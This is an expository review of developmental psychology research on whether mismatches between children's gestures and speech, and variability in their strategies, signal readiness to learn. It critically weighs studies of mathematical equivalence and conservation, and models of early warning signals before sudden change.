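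The pretests support the idea that correct strategies come first in gesture. Of the 58 children who gestured, 35 were discordant and 23 concordant. Discordant children had an average of 3.37 strategies, against 2.09 for concordant children, mostly because they had more strategies that appeared only in gesture. Before any lesson, 34 of the 58 had produced at least one correct strategy, 26 of them only in gesture and the other 8 in both gesture and speech. No child had a correct strategy only in speech, which would be surprising if children often expressed correct strategies in speech first.

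These figures also strengthen the concern about a head start, because more than half of the children had already shown a correct strategy in their gestures.

Alibali and Goldin-Meadow also found that children who gestured on the pretest learned more from a brief lesson than children who did not, which fits the pattern in the 1988 data. Only 5 of the 63 children never gestured on the pretest, so this comparison is again based on very few children.

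Children in the discordant state don't always progress. Church followed children's progress in conservation for several months without teaching them. Many went from expressing two ideas per problem to expressing a single idea that was still wrong, as Goldin-Meadow and colleagues acknowledge. They take this to mean that a child in transition needs suitable teaching to progress. Anyone who used mismatch to predict progress without teaching would have been wrong about these children.

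Vague explanations are another proposed sign. Alibali and Goldin-Meadow cite Graham and Perry (1993) and Siegler and Jenkins for the argument that learners on the brink of change often explain themselves vaguely. Their own account could explain this, because a child whose new idea is available only in gesture may try to put it into words and fail, producing a vague sentence with a clear gesture. Coders count this as a mismatch, so the two signs overlap. In Alibali's 1999 study, vagueness would be a weak sign on its own because very few spoken explanations were too vague to classify.

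The drop in the number of strategies at the end of the cycle may depend on the task. Stokes and colleagues note that in arithmetic the number stays stable after children master the skill, and that adults still use several strategies for simple sums. Counting and remembering both give the right answer to 3 + 5, so there is little reason to abandon either. A child who understands equivalence has more reason to stop adding all the numbers, because that gives the wrong answer.

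Another question is how much variety is normal. Deanna Kuhn's *Microgenetic Study of Change* (1995) treats it as an open question whether the potential for change is specific to periods of transition. Bower describes a study in which Chen and Siegler watched 86 toddlers try to get a toy from the middle of a table with a choice of six tools, only one of which worked well. Nearly all of them used three or four strategies, including leaning across the table and asking their mothers for help. When almost all learners vary their strategies, that variety is little help in identifying which ones are about to change.

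### Alibali's five lessons

Alibali tested the cycle with many more children. Her final sample was 143 third and fourth graders, with an average age of 9 years 8 months. She measured variability as the number of strategies a child expressed in speech or gesture, and as the number of mismatches. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75. Children with only one strategy could not mismatch, but this did not fully account for the correlation, which was still 0.67 among children with at least two strategies.

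Each child worked through three problems during the lesson. The control group received no feedback. Children in the feedback group learned whether their answers were right and, when they were wrong, heard a request to think of another way. The other three groups received the same feedback, along with one of three explanations:

- **Principle:** the two sides of the problem have to be equal.
- **Analogy:** the problem is like a teeter-totter, which balances only if both sides weigh the same.
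- **Procedure:** one number appears on both sides, so you only need to add the others.

The results varied greatly with the lesson. In the table, a child "changed abruptly" if they used at least one new strategy on the posttest and none of their pretest strategies.

| Lesson | Children | Average mismatches on the pretest (of 6) | Blackboard problems correct afterwards | Children who voiced a correct strategy for the first time | Children who changed abruptly |
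|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 2.15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback | 29 | 2.03 | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| Principle | 28 | 2.04 | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Analogy | 28 | 1.93 | 30% | 32% | 21% |
| Procedure | 32 | 1.00 | 58% | 78% | 47% |

The procedure lesson helped the most children, but they learned something narrow. On the written test, 91% of the procedure group improved, by an average of about 6 problems out of 18. Only 36% of the analogy group improved, but those who did gained about 12, and some could solve problems in which no number appeared on both sides, which almost nobody in the procedure group could do.

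In Alibali's study, neither the number of strategies nor the number of gesture–speech mismatches on the pretest predicted children's learning on problems like those in the lesson, or their transfer to easier or harder new types. Alibali had expected children with more variability to learn more, especially on the harder problems.

Variability didn't predict who would come up with new strategies either. If change runs in a cycle, children with few strategies should be more likely to add new ones. If variability is a sign of readiness, children with many should be more likely to pick up the correct strategy. Alibali found neither pattern, whether she counted any new strategy, any new spoken one, or only correct spoken ones. The relationship might have differed between lessons, but she had too few children in each group to tell.

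Average variability fell a little over the session, from 2.48 to 2.24 strategies and from 1.80 to 1.48 mismatches. Afterwards, 27% of the children used more strategies, 37% used fewer, and 36% used the same number. The size of these changes did not depend reliably on the lesson. Before the lesson, the control and feedback groups had been at least as variable as the groups that later learned. High variability was evidently common among children who could not solve these problems.

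### Dropping strategies and changing abruptly

Having more strategies on the pretest did strongly predict that a child would drop at least one by the posttest. Alibali takes this as support for the contraction half of the cycle.

Some of this pattern would be expected anyway, because a child with more strategies has more to drop. Suppose that each strategy independently has a 40% chance of disappearing between the tests, whatever the child's state. A child with one strategy then has a 40% chance of dropping at least one, while a child with three has a 78% chance. Alibali considers a different artefact, regression to the mean, in which extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time. She rejects it because it would also make children with few strategies likely to add some, and they weren't. Her argument doesn't rule out the effect of having more strategies to drop.

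The control group shows roughly how much the measure changes without teaching. Of these children, 62% dropped a strategy, the same as in the feedback group and not far below the 72% in the procedure group. Another measure, the production of new strategies, reached 35%, always in gesture alone. Alibali accepts that the children may already have had these strategies and not expressed them on the pretest.

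She calculates that a child with four strategies would fail to show a given one only 3% of the time. But this assumes 12 chances to show it, six in speech and six in gesture. A strategy that a child can express only in gesture has at most six chances, and children gestured in about six in ten explanations. With four gestured explanations and four equally likely strategies, a given strategy would fail to appear about 32% of the time. Some of the strategies that children seemed to drop, particularly the gestured ones, probably failed to appear by chance.

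When Alibali looked only at spoken strategies, children with more strategies were more likely to drop one, but children with more mismatches were less likely to. The children with more mismatches tended to abandon strategies they had expressed in gesture and keep those they had expressed in speech. This fits poorly with the idea that a mismatch shows a wrong belief weakening. But it is hard to know how far to trust the result, because the two measures of variability were so closely correlated that a regression may not separate their effects reliably.

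Children also often dropped correct strategies they had expressed in gesture. On the pretest, 38 children gestured a correct strategy that they never put into words, and 29 of them had dropped at least one such strategy by the posttest. Even among the children who received one of the three explanations, 13 of 20 had dropped one. A few may have replaced one correct strategy with another.

In Church and Goldin-Meadow's 1986 conservation study, most of the children who first voiced a correct reason after the lesson had already gestured it on the pretest. In Alibali's study, most had not. Her figures imply that 37 children voiced a correct strategy for the first time, and that 34 of them voiced at least one that they had not gestured before either. The procedure lesson explains many of these cases because it gave the children a strategy. But 10 of the 12 children who learned from the principle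 or the analogy also voiced a correct strategy they had not gestured before.

Of the 117 children whose strategies changed, 28 (24%) changed abruptly, replacing their whole repertoire. Abrupt change was more common among children with low variability. This link was significant when variability was measured by mismatches and fell just short of significance when it was measured by number of strategies (p = .09). Here too, the definition partly explains the link, since a child with one strategy has only one to drop. If each strategy independently had a 40% chance of disappearing, a child with three would lose them all only 6% of the time.

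Still, abrupt change is a problem for the claim that learners normally pass through a mixed state. Among the 34 children who acquired a correct spoken strategy that was new in both speech and gesture, 56% changed abruptly, even though Alibali looked for traces of the old strategies in gesture as well as speech. Because the comparison used only the two tests, it could have missed a short mixed phase during the three lesson problems. If so, the phase lasted a few minutes, and an observer would have had little time to use it.

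### Did poor learning hide an effect?

Alibali suggests that variability may have failed to predict learning because so few children learned.

The 55 children in the control and feedback groups provide almost no evidence on whether mismatch predicts learning, because so few of them improved. The procedure group is also a poor test, because 29 of its 32 children improved on the written test. That group also started with half as many mismatches as the others, and Perry's team would not expect mismatch to matter after a lesson in a routine. The most useful test therefore comes from the 56 children who heard the principle or the analogy, of whom only 12 voiced a correct strategy for the first time. This informative part of Alibali's study was not much larger than the 1988 equivalence study, which had 14 successful learners among 37 children.

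The principle lesson may also have been worse than the 1988 one. Alibali's experimenter kept her hands still, and some children may not have known which numbers she meant by phrases like "before the equal sign". One child tried to make the right side of the equation equal to the first number on the left.

The null result is weaker evidence than the sample of 143 suggests. Alibali added a predictor to her model only when it significantly improved the fit, and she does not estimate how large an effect she might have missed. Her data are compatible with a moderate advantage for variable children.

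But if about a dozen learners are too few for a null result to count heavily against the sign, the 14 in the 1988 study are too few to establish that the effect is large. Alibali, who had helped develop the theory, expected to find the effect, and her failure to find it makes it more likely that the first estimate was too high. It does not cancel the later positive result with balance beams, which came from more children and a different task.

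Popular and scholarly summaries have been less cautious. Bower reports that children who began with three or more spoken strategies did better after instruction, and describes lessons that match those in Alibali's study. Alibali's published analysis does not include this result. She counted gestured and spoken strategies together, which does not rule out a link with speech alone, but children voiced only about one and a half strategies on average before the lesson, so those with three or more must have been a small minority. In 2024 Seccia and Goldin-Meadow still stated without qualification that children who produce mismatches on a mathematics problem are ready to learn it.

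## Experiments: does producing variability cause learning?

A mismatch can predict learning without causing it. A child who says she added all the numbers while her fingers group the two that should be added already has some idea of grouping, which could help her follow a lesson even if she didn't gesture.

The prediction studies of 1986 and 1988 can't establish whether mismatches cause learning, even with larger samples, because the experimenters didn't control which children produced mismatches. To find out, an experimenter has to change what children do and see whether they learn more.

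A mismatch combines a gesture with a second idea, and either could help a child learn. Moving the hands might draw the child's attention to the right numbers or make a strategy easier to remember. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues propose that having two ideas active at once prepares a child to change. Separating these explanations requires a comparison group of children whose gestures only repeat their words, and several of the experiments don't have one.

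### Telling children to gesture

In *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning*, Broaders, Cook and colleagues (2007) told children to gesture while explaining their answers to mathematics problems they couldn't yet solve. The children then showed strategies in their gestures that they had not shown before, although their answers were still wrong. After a lesson, they solved an average of 1.5 more problems than children told not to gesture, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

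A difference in prior knowledge can't easily explain this result. The experimenters decided which children would gesture, so the two groups should have known about the same amount beforehand. If gestures only revealed what children knew, getting children to gesture should not have affected learning.

However, the ban on gesturing may have held the other group back. *Effects of Learning With Gesture on Children's Understanding of a New Language Concept* (Wakefield and James, 2015) describes experiments in which people who had to keep information in mind while doing another task remembered more if they were free to gesture during it. A child who has to hold her hands still may likewise have less attention left for the problem. A comparison with children given no instructions about their hands would show how much of the difference came from the ban.

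The instruction to gesture also changed both whether children gestured and how many strategies they expressed. Wakefield and James report that, among children required to gesture, those who produced mismatches benefited more from the lesson than those who produced matches, which suggests that expressing a second idea matters. But the children, not the experimenters, determined whether their gestures matched their words, so the concern about a head start applies here too.

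### Giving children the second idea

Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell (2009), in *Gesturing Gives Children New Ideas About Math*, also controlled what the gestures conveyed. On a problem like 3 + 4 + 9 = __ + 9, some children learned to point to the 3 and the 4 with two fingers in a V, and then to the blank, which expresses the grouping strategy. The lesson taught the equalizer strategy, which is to make both sides equal, so these children produced a mismatch between two correct strategies. A second group pointed the V at the wrong pair, the 4 and the 9, and a third group did not gesture.

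The children who made the correct gesture learned the most, followed by those who made the partly correct one, and then those who made none. *Support of mathematical thinking through embodied cognition* adds that nobody told the children what the movements meant. They had to work out the grouping strategy from their own hand movements, and the correct gesture helped to the extent that they later put that strategy into words.

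The first two groups moved their hands in nearly the same way, and both groups' gestures conveyed something different from the spoken strategy. If moving the hands or expressing two ideas were all that mattered, the two groups should have learned equally. The correct gesture had an advantage because it came close to giving the answer, by showing which two numbers to add and where to write the total. The experiment is good evidence that children can learn a strategy by performing it, but in effect it taught them grouping without words.

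It is harder to tell why the partly correct gesture worked better than no gesture. The cause could have been the movement, the hint that two of the numbers belong together, or the presence of a second idea. Including a group whose gestures repeated the equalizer strategy would have helped distinguish these explanations.

None of the experiments with scripted gestures taught children two wrong strategies, so they don't show whether inconsistency helps when neither strategy gives the child part of the answer.

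### Gestures that repeat the words

If gesturing itself helps children learn, it should help even when it expresses the same idea as their speech. *Gesturing May Not Always Make Learning Last* (Byrd, McNeil and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2008 experiment by Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow that found this effect. Before and during a lesson on equivalence, children copied the equalizer strategy in words, in gesture, or in both. To gesture it, they swept one hand under the left side of the problem and then the other under the right side. The three groups did about equally well immediately after the lesson, but the children who had gestured did better on a later test. Saying the words as well made no difference.

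Byrd and colleagues tried the same gesture with 70 children who had failed every pretest problem. One group said, "I want to make one side equal to the other side". A second group said it while gesturing, and a third said it while moving their eyes across the problem, guided by an arrow. The researchers included the third group because gesture might work simply by drawing children's eyes back and forth across the equal sign.

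Again the groups did equally well immediately after the lesson, but four weeks later the children who had gestured had retained less than those who had only spoken. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = .011) after adjusting for each child's score on the first test. It remained when the researchers excluded children who had gestured a correct strategy on the pretest.

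Byrd and colleagues suggest that gesturing may have been awkward in their experiment. The children sat at a laptop and copied a teacher on video, whereas those in the 2008 study stood at a board with a teacher. The children in the newer experiment also found the gesture hard to copy, scoring 4.9 out of 9 for accuracy, compared with 7.9 for those who only repeated the sentence. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The data also don't clearly support the explanation about copying. Children who copied the gesture more accurately did not retain significantly more (p = .29), although this was a weak test with only 24 children in the group. On this evidence, gesturing about a single idea doesn't reliably make learning last.

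Wakefield and James compared gestures that repeat a spoken explanation with gestures that add an idea to it. They taught 90 children, aged 6 to 8, what a palindrome is, using invented words with a missing letter, such as BEW_B. All the children learned to say that a palindrome reads the same forwards and backwards. The matching group swept a hand under the word in one direction and then the other. The mismatching group pointed to the two outermost letters at once, and then to the next two letters in, which conveys that the word is symmetrical. A third group spoke without gesturing.

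Seventeen of the 30 children in each gesture group solved at least half of the posttest problems, compared with 13 of the 30 who only spoke. The second idea had no detectable benefit. With groups this small, however, either kind of gesture could still have an advantage of about 25 percentage points over the other.

It is also uncertain whether gesturing was better than not gesturing. In the whole sample, 34 of 60 children succeeded with gesture and 13 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .23 on a chi-squared test). Wakefield and James report a benefit only among the 36 children who were good at sounding out unfamiliar words.

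Wakefield and James suggest that a scripted mismatch may not affect a child the way a natural one does. A child who produces a mismatch spontaneously has come up with both ideas herself, whereas a child who memorises a sentence and a movement may treat them as two unrelated things to remember. If so, the experiment changed what the children expressed without giving them two ideas to compare, and it provides little evidence about the effect of holding two ideas. Natural mismatches might then predict learning because of the child's state of mind, which copying the behaviour would not reproduce.

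With equivalence problems, a second strategy does seem to help. Kersey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which children learned more when speech and gesture conveyed different strategies than when both conveyed the same one or when the children received both strategies in speech.

The tasks may explain why the results differ. Grouping gives a child a quick way to find the missing number, but the sentence about making the sides equal does not. A child learns little from symmetry that she couldn't get from reading the word in both directions. A second idea may help when it is useful for the problem, and simply having two ideas may help much less.

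### What teachers do with a mismatch

A mismatch could also cause learning indirectly, by changing how an adult teaches the child. It would then be a useful sign even if producing it did nothing for the child directly. Seccia and Goldin-Meadow say this indirect effect requires teachers to be able to read the gestures and to teach to the ideas they find there.

People seem to take in others' gestures without trying. Goldin-Meadow and Alibali (2013) describe interviews in which the interviewer asked what else a man had been wearing while miming putting on a hat. The man had not worn a hat, but interviewees mentioned one as often as when the interviewer asked what colour his hat was.

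In the study of eight teachers mentioned earlier (Goldin-Meadow and Singer, 2003), the teachers offered a wider range of strategies to children who produced mismatches, and more often gave those children one strategy in speech and a different one in gesture. This fits the idea that adults notice mismatches and respond to them, but the teachers could see and hear everything the children did, so they may have been reacting to something else, such as hesitation. Offering more strategies is also a less specific response than addressing the particular idea a child expressed in gesture.

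In *Children Learn When Their Teacher's Gestures and Speech Differ*, Singer and Goldin-Meadow (2005) then tested whether this style of teaching works. They taught equivalence to 160 third and fourth graders, using either one or two strategies in speech. The teacher made no gestures, gestures for the same strategy, or gestures for a different one. These combinations gave six kinds of lesson, with about 27 children in each if the groups were equal.

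Children were likely to benefit from the teacher's gestures only when these conveyed a different strategy from the speech, and a second strategy promoted learning only when the teacher gestured it. The experiment is better than most at separating the effect of gesture from the effect of teaching a second strategy. The second strategy may have helped only in gesture because a child can take in a gesture while listening, but has to remember one spoken explanation while hearing the next.

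An earlier study by Goldin-Meadow's group suggests the opposite. According to *Embodied Learning*, children repeated a teacher's spoken strategy more often when the teacher also made a matching gesture than when the teacher didn't gesture. A gesture that conveyed something different had no such benefit. Both findings can be right, because repeating a teacher's strategy during a lesson is different from learning from the lesson. A gesture that conveys something else might distract a child from the teacher's words and still give her a useful idea.

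In the 2005 experiment, the variation was in the teaching, so it doesn't show that a child's own inconsistency causes learning. It also doesn't show that teachers need to watch for mismatches. Scientific American's *Hands in the Air* says that children learn better from "tailor-made instruction", but the experiment compared lessons without testing whether fitting them to each child's gestures helps. If most children learn more when the teacher gestures a second strategy, a teacher can do this for the whole class. To show that reading mismatches is worth the effort, an experiment would have to compare teachers who adapt to each child's gestures with teachers who give every child the same good lesson.

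### Exploring before the lesson

Experimenters can also change strategy variability without gesture. In 2012 Marci DeCaro and Bethany Rittle-Johnson had 159 children explore unfamiliar equivalence problems, some before instruction and some after it, and recorded which strategies they tried. The children who explored first tried more varied strategies and ended up understanding equivalence better.

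Exploring first also made children better at judging how well they were doing and more attentive to the features of the problems, and either of these effects could have prepared them for the instruction. The difference in variety is partly due to the design, since a child who has just learned a correct strategy has little reason to try others.

In a more direct test, researchers would let every child explore first, but ask half of them for several ways to solve each problem and the other half for only one. If the first half then learned more from the same lesson, trying several strategies would be a likely cause.

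### Which lesson suits which child

Two experiments from 2024 randomly assigned children to lessons, or looked across lessons, and asked whether children's gestures beforehand predicted which lesson would work.

In *Learners' Spontaneous Gesture Before a Math Lesson Predicts the Efficacy of Seeing*, Congdon, Wakefield and colleagues (2024) looked at whether children gestured at all when explaining problems before the lesson. During the lesson, children made gestures, watched someone else make them, or handled objects. Children who had gestured beforehand retained more and did better on new kinds of problems if they made or watched gestures than if they handled objects. For children who had not gestured, making gestures worked less well than handling objects, including for initial learning.

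The children who did not gesture benefited from the lesson with objects, so they were not simply poor learners. This matters for the dispute over the 1988 study, in which none of the seven children who never gestured learned the concept, because some of them might have learned it from a different kind of lesson. It also suggests a limit to the 2007 result, since telling every child to gesture may not suit those who don't gesture naturally.

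Kersey and colleagues tested mismatch itself in two studies, each with 71 children who had failed every pretest problem. In the first study, every child learned to say the equalizer sentence while carrying out the grouping strategy by hand. Half used the V gesture, and the other half picked up magnetic number tiles and held them over the blank. Both groups practised the same two ideas, and only the kind of movement differed. In the second study, children practised both movements, in one order or the other.

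| Hand movements in the lesson | Correct the same day | Correct the next day | Correct after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | 53% | 54% | 63% |
| Moving tiles | 47% | 49% | 42% |
| Moving tiles, then gesture | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| Gesture, then moving tiles | 54% | 52% | 48% |

In the first study, children who gestured continued to improve after the lesson, while those who moved tiles did not, and the difference in trends was significant (p = .003). This is evidence that gesture has an effect when the number of ideas is held constant. It is compatible with Byrd's result, because Byrd compared gesturing with speaking alone, and the gesture in that experiment didn't add a second strategy.

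Pretest mismatches did not predict how well children did after the lesson in either study (p = .84 and p = .79). In the first study, children who produced mismatches had expressed an average of 3.5 strategies before the lesson, compared with 2.0 for the other children who gestured, so having more strategies gave them no clear advantage either. These comparisons left out children who never gestured, so they test the narrower claim that mismatch matters among children who gesture. But each included only about 50 children and used the low threshold of a single mismatch.

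Kersey and colleagues suggest that their lessons helped both groups equally because all the children learned through two consistent routes, speech and movement. If mismatching children normally do better because they have a second idea, a lesson that gives everyone a second idea could remove their advantage. That would be consistent with the second idea helping to cause learning. But the studies had no lesson with only one idea, so they can't show that mismatching children would have learned more than the others from such a lesson. Mismatch may not have predicted learning in these children at all.

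In the second study, mismatch did help predict which order of practice suited a child. Children who had produced no mismatches did better when they moved tiles before gesturing (p = .047), while the order made no detectable difference for the other children. Kersey and colleagues take this as a sign that the children without mismatches were less ready and needed something concrete first. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis with only 24 children who produced no mismatches, and the children who did produce them did not do better overall.

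## Theory: why inconsistency might accompany change

Inconsistent children learned more than other children from some lessons but not all, so an explanation of the link between inconsistency and learning should also account for when it appears. Psychologists have suggested that an inconsistent child has two ideas in mind at once, is choosing among competing strategies, is losing a stable way of thinking, or is struggling to coordinate hands and voice on a hard task. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

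### Two ideas at once

In Goldin-Meadow and colleagues' model, a child produces an explanation by first picking one of the strategies she has for the problem. If she can express it in both words and gesture, she does, and her explanation is a match. If she can express it only in gesture, she gestures it and picks another strategy to put into words, which makes a mismatch.

Suppose a child has two strategies that she can both say and gesture, and a third that she can only gesture. If she picks one of the three at random for each problem, she should pick one of the first two on two thirds of the problems, and so produce four matches in six explanations. If she instead chose what to say and what to gesture independently, she would have two strategies to say and three to gesture, so the chance of a match would be 2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or two matches in six.

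Goldin-Meadow and colleagues tested both versions against the pretests of the 58 gesturing children described earlier, of whom 23 were concordant and 35 discordant. Their model predicted 20 concordant and 38 discordant children. The version in which gesture and speech are chosen independently predicted 10 and 48, a significantly worse fit. Gesture and speech therefore seem to draw on one shared set of ideas.

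The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the researchers used the same six explanations to estimate each child's strategies and to check their predictions about matches. A child who mismatches often will tend to show more gesture-only strategies, so the two counts were bound to be related. They did rule out an extreme form of this problem. When they counted only the mismatches that a child's gesture-only strategies made unavoidable, they predicted just 9 discordant children. A stronger test would estimate the strategies from one set of problems and predict the matches on another.

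The model also describes only how children explain their answers. A child might solve the problem with one idea and think of the other when an adult asks her to explain.

Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum, Garber and Church tested this possibility in 1993. They reasoned that considering two strategies takes more effort than considering one and leaves less attention for anything else. They asked children to solve equivalence problems while remembering a list of words. Discordant and concordant children did equally badly on the problems, getting almost none right. But the discordant children remembered fewer of the words, so they seemed to be putting more effort into the problems.

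A poor memory probably doesn't explain the result, because the children's extra effort appeared only on the problems they had earlier given mismatching explanations for. But a child might also work harder because she has just one strategy, doubts it, and keeps checking it. Researchers could make a better case that she has two strategies by detecting the second while she is solving the problem, for example by testing whether she recognises its answer unusually quickly.

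### Do children believe what their hands convey?

The two-ideas account also depends on coders reading gestures correctly. When a child points to all four numbers, she may be considering adding them all, or she may only be showing where the numbers are. In *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands*, Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) looked for the same knowledge in a task without gesture.

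Fourth graders first solved and explained six equivalence problems. A second experimenter then showed them six possible answers to each of six more problems and asked whether each answer was right (4 points), maybe right (3), maybe wrong (2) or wrong (1). Each answer came from a common strategy, so the rating showed how acceptable the child found that strategy.

Of the 55 children in the final sample, 18 had expressed at least one of the six strategies only in gesture. The researchers excluded one, who had rated strategies he never used above those he did. The other 17 gave average ratings of 2.99 to strategies they had put into words, 2.05 to those they had only gestured, and 1.55 to those they had not expressed at all. The difference between the last two was significant (p < .001). A preference for right answers can't explain this difference, because it also appeared among the eight children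 who had gestured wrong strategies when the researchers compared only ratings of wrong answers.

This is good evidence that the gestures reflect real knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the children held two competing beliefs, because their average rating of the gestured strategies was 2.05, close to "maybe wrong". They found these strategies more plausible than ones they had never expressed, but mostly did not accept them. The children also gave their explanations before the ratings, so gesturing a strategy may have drawn their attention to it and raised its rating.

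Another difficulty is that children who are not about to change may also find two answers plausible. In a 1989 study by Acredolo, O'Connor and Horobin, three Sesame Street puppets gave different answers to a conservation problem, and children from kindergarten to sixth grade judged how likely each was to be right. On a number problem, 33% thought more than one answer could be right, and on an area problem 74% did. Many children who reliably passed the standard tests still thought the wrong answer might be right. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues reply that accepting someone else's idea is different from coming up with it while solving a problem. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that uncertainty alone does not show that a child is in transition.

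Goldin-Meadow and colleagues also propose a way to study children who never gesture, whom the earlier studies had to count as concordant or leave out. The word-memory task could identify those who are working unusually hard on the problems and may have two ideas in mind. If these children learn well from a lesson, having two ideas helps even when a child doesn't express them. If they learn little, producing a mismatch may itself matter. The researchers expect these children to learn, but perhaps less than children who also produce mismatches.

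### A signal to teachers

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the distance between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help. Teaching should aim at this zone, but a teacher usually finds it only by trying to teach. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that adults can identify the zone beforehand from a mismatch between a child's gestures and speech.

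This requires adults to pick up the ideas in children's gestures, and they seem to. In a 1992 study by Goldin-Meadow, Wein and Chang, teachers and college students watched children explain conservation problems. The adults were less certain about what a child knew when the child had produced mismatches, and they often included ideas from the gestures in their descriptions. One adult said the child who had paired the checkers only in gesture was reasoning by one-to-one correspondence. Few adults mentioned gesture, so they may not have known where they got their impressions.

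It is less clear that the child will learn the gestured idea next. Most learners did in the 1986 conservation study, but not in Alibali's. The zone of proximal development may also be a poor guide to later performance. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues cite a study in which 9-year-olds who excelled at a reasoning task with a partner did not always do better than others when working alone.

### Competition among strategies

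In Siegler's explanation, a child knows several strategies for one kind of problem and chooses among them from one problem to the next. The child doesn't need to have two ideas at the same moment. Over time, the child gradually uses the strategies that work well more often, and sometimes adds new ones. Bower reports that Siegler describes this as "overlapping waves", in contrast to a staircase on which the child leaves one step for the next.

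A calculation shows why variety might speed up learning. Suppose a child has a good strategy that succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one that succeeds 50% of the time, and that after some practice she uses each in proportion to its successes. If she began by using the good strategy on 10% of problems, she will use it on 17% after practice. If she began at 50%, she will move to 64%, and if she began at 90%, to 94%. She changes fastest when she uses both strategies often. If she has never used the good strategy, practice can't make it more common.

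If both of a child's strategies always fail, mixing them doesn't help her, because neither has any successes to build on. The account therefore predicts that variety helps when a child's strategies differ in quality and she can tell which work better. This was true of preschoolers learning to add, whose strategies were all valid but some were quicker. Most children who fail equivalence problems are switching between wrong strategies, so they have no better one to favor. This could be why variability predicted so little in Alibali's study.

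The account explains abrupt change less well. Selection takes time, during which old and new strategies have to coexist, yet about a quarter of the children whose strategies changed in Alibali's study replaced all of them at once. Researchers could test the account by comparing children with the same overall success rate but different amounts of variation in the quality of their strategies. If practice did not help the children with better strategies to choose from, the account would be wrong about why variety matters.

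### Losing stability before a jump

Another explanation comes from the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when conditions change gradually. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, apply it to conservation, developing their 1992 proposal. They suppose a child's performance depends on how misleading the problem looks and on the child's cognitive capacity. When both are high, conserving and failing to conserve are both stable states, and a child can be in either.

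In their model, the stable levels of performance, X, are solutions of X³ − aX − b = 0. Roughly, a is large when both influences are strong, and b rises as capacity increases relative to misleadingness. With a fixed at 3, there is a stable low level at −1.73 and a stable high level at 1.73 when b = 0. As b rises toward 2, a child at the low level improves only slightly, to −1. At b = 2, the low level disappears and performance jumps to 2. The child would fall back only if b dropped to −2. This dependence on past states is called hysteresis.

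The pull that returns a child to the low level after a small disturbance weakens before that level disappears. It is proportional to 3X² − a, which is 6 when b = 0, about 1.2 when b = 1.9, and zero when b = 2. An observer who could detect this weakening would have warning of the jump.

The pull is not directly visible, but it affects how performance fluctuates. Let k be the rate at which a deviation from the usual level shrinks, and s the strength of the random disturbances. In a short time dt, the return removes a fraction 2k·dt of the variance (the average squared deviation), while the disturbances add s²·dt. The variance settles where the two balance:

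variance = s²/2k

In one unit of time, a deviation shrinks on average to e^(−k) of its size. The disturbances that arrive in the meantime have nothing to do with the earlier deviation, so the correlation between readings one unit apart is also e^(−k). Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, give general formulas that lead to the same results once the system has settled. With s = 1:

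| Return rate k | Variance | Correlation between readings one unit apart | Time for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | 6.9 |

As the old state weakens, performance should stray further from its usual level and take longer to come back. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

The derivation assumes that deviations are small, that k falls slowly enough for the fluctuations to adjust, and that the disturbances are independent of one another and keep the same strength. If s doubled while k stayed at 1, the variance would rise from 0.5 to 2 with no loss of stability, but the correlation would still be 0.37. Looking for a rise in both variance and correlation is therefore safer than relying on variance alone.

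### When the warning fails

A system can also jump without losing stability first. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) distinguish jumps caused by lost stability from those caused by a large random disturbance or by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. A child who suddenly understands because a teacher shows her the answer might be more like a system that jumps because of a large disturbance.

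Pavithran and Sujith tested the warning signs on a tube of air with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. When they raised the heating power far enough, the air began to oscillate strongly and regularly. The correlation between successive pressure readings rose well before the oscillations started, but the variance began to rise only at about the time they did. The warning was shorter when the researchers raised the power faster. Variance can therefore be the less useful sign even in a system that does lose stability.

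Variance can even fall before a change. Titus and colleagues consider a system whose stable region gets narrower without getting shallower. If the width halves, the return rate quadruples. If k = 1 and s = 1 at the start, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the correlation from 0.37 to 0.02, so the system looks steadier. But the edge is now closer, and the system is as likely to leave the region in a given time as it was before in a period four times as long.

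Titus and colleagues simulated an animal population whose territory was shrinking. Variance and correlation both fell by more than half, but the population collapsed in all 5,000 runs. The researchers also note that a system could narrow and lose stability at the same time, and the two effects might then cancel out and leave no sign. Anyone looking for a warning sign therefore needs to know what kind of change is coming before deciding whether to look for more variability or less.

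### Eleven sessions of conservation

Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for these signs in 101 children aged 6 to 10, who took a computerised conservation test 11 times in seven months. In 24 children, correct reasoning increased sharply between two consecutive sessions, about three weeks apart. One child changed during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session.

The researchers aligned these children's records at the moment of change and found that a step fitted them much better than a steady rise. This was expected because they had selected children whose scores rose sharply. They acknowledge that, with sessions so far apart, a fast but continuous improvement could also look like a step.

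The evidence on variability was mixed. Children answered some items twice in a session. Those who changed during the study were sometimes inconsistent, but less often than a small group who were mostly guessing or using irrelevant strategies. The children who changed also did not typically switch back and forth between strategies.

Some children answered "equal" to every question, including those where the amounts differed, perhaps because they had just discovered that pouring doesn't change an amount and were applying this too widely. This unusual strategy was more common among the 31 children who at some point used both conserving and nonconserving strategies. They accounted for 15 of its 27 uses (p = .01). The test treats the 27 uses as independent, although one child could contribute several.

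Only seven of the 31 children used the strategy just before they began to conserve, so someone watching for it as a warning would have missed most of the changes. It is also a strange example of instability, since a child who always says "equal" is consistent. Van der Maas and Molenaar themselves are unsure whether it counts as instability.

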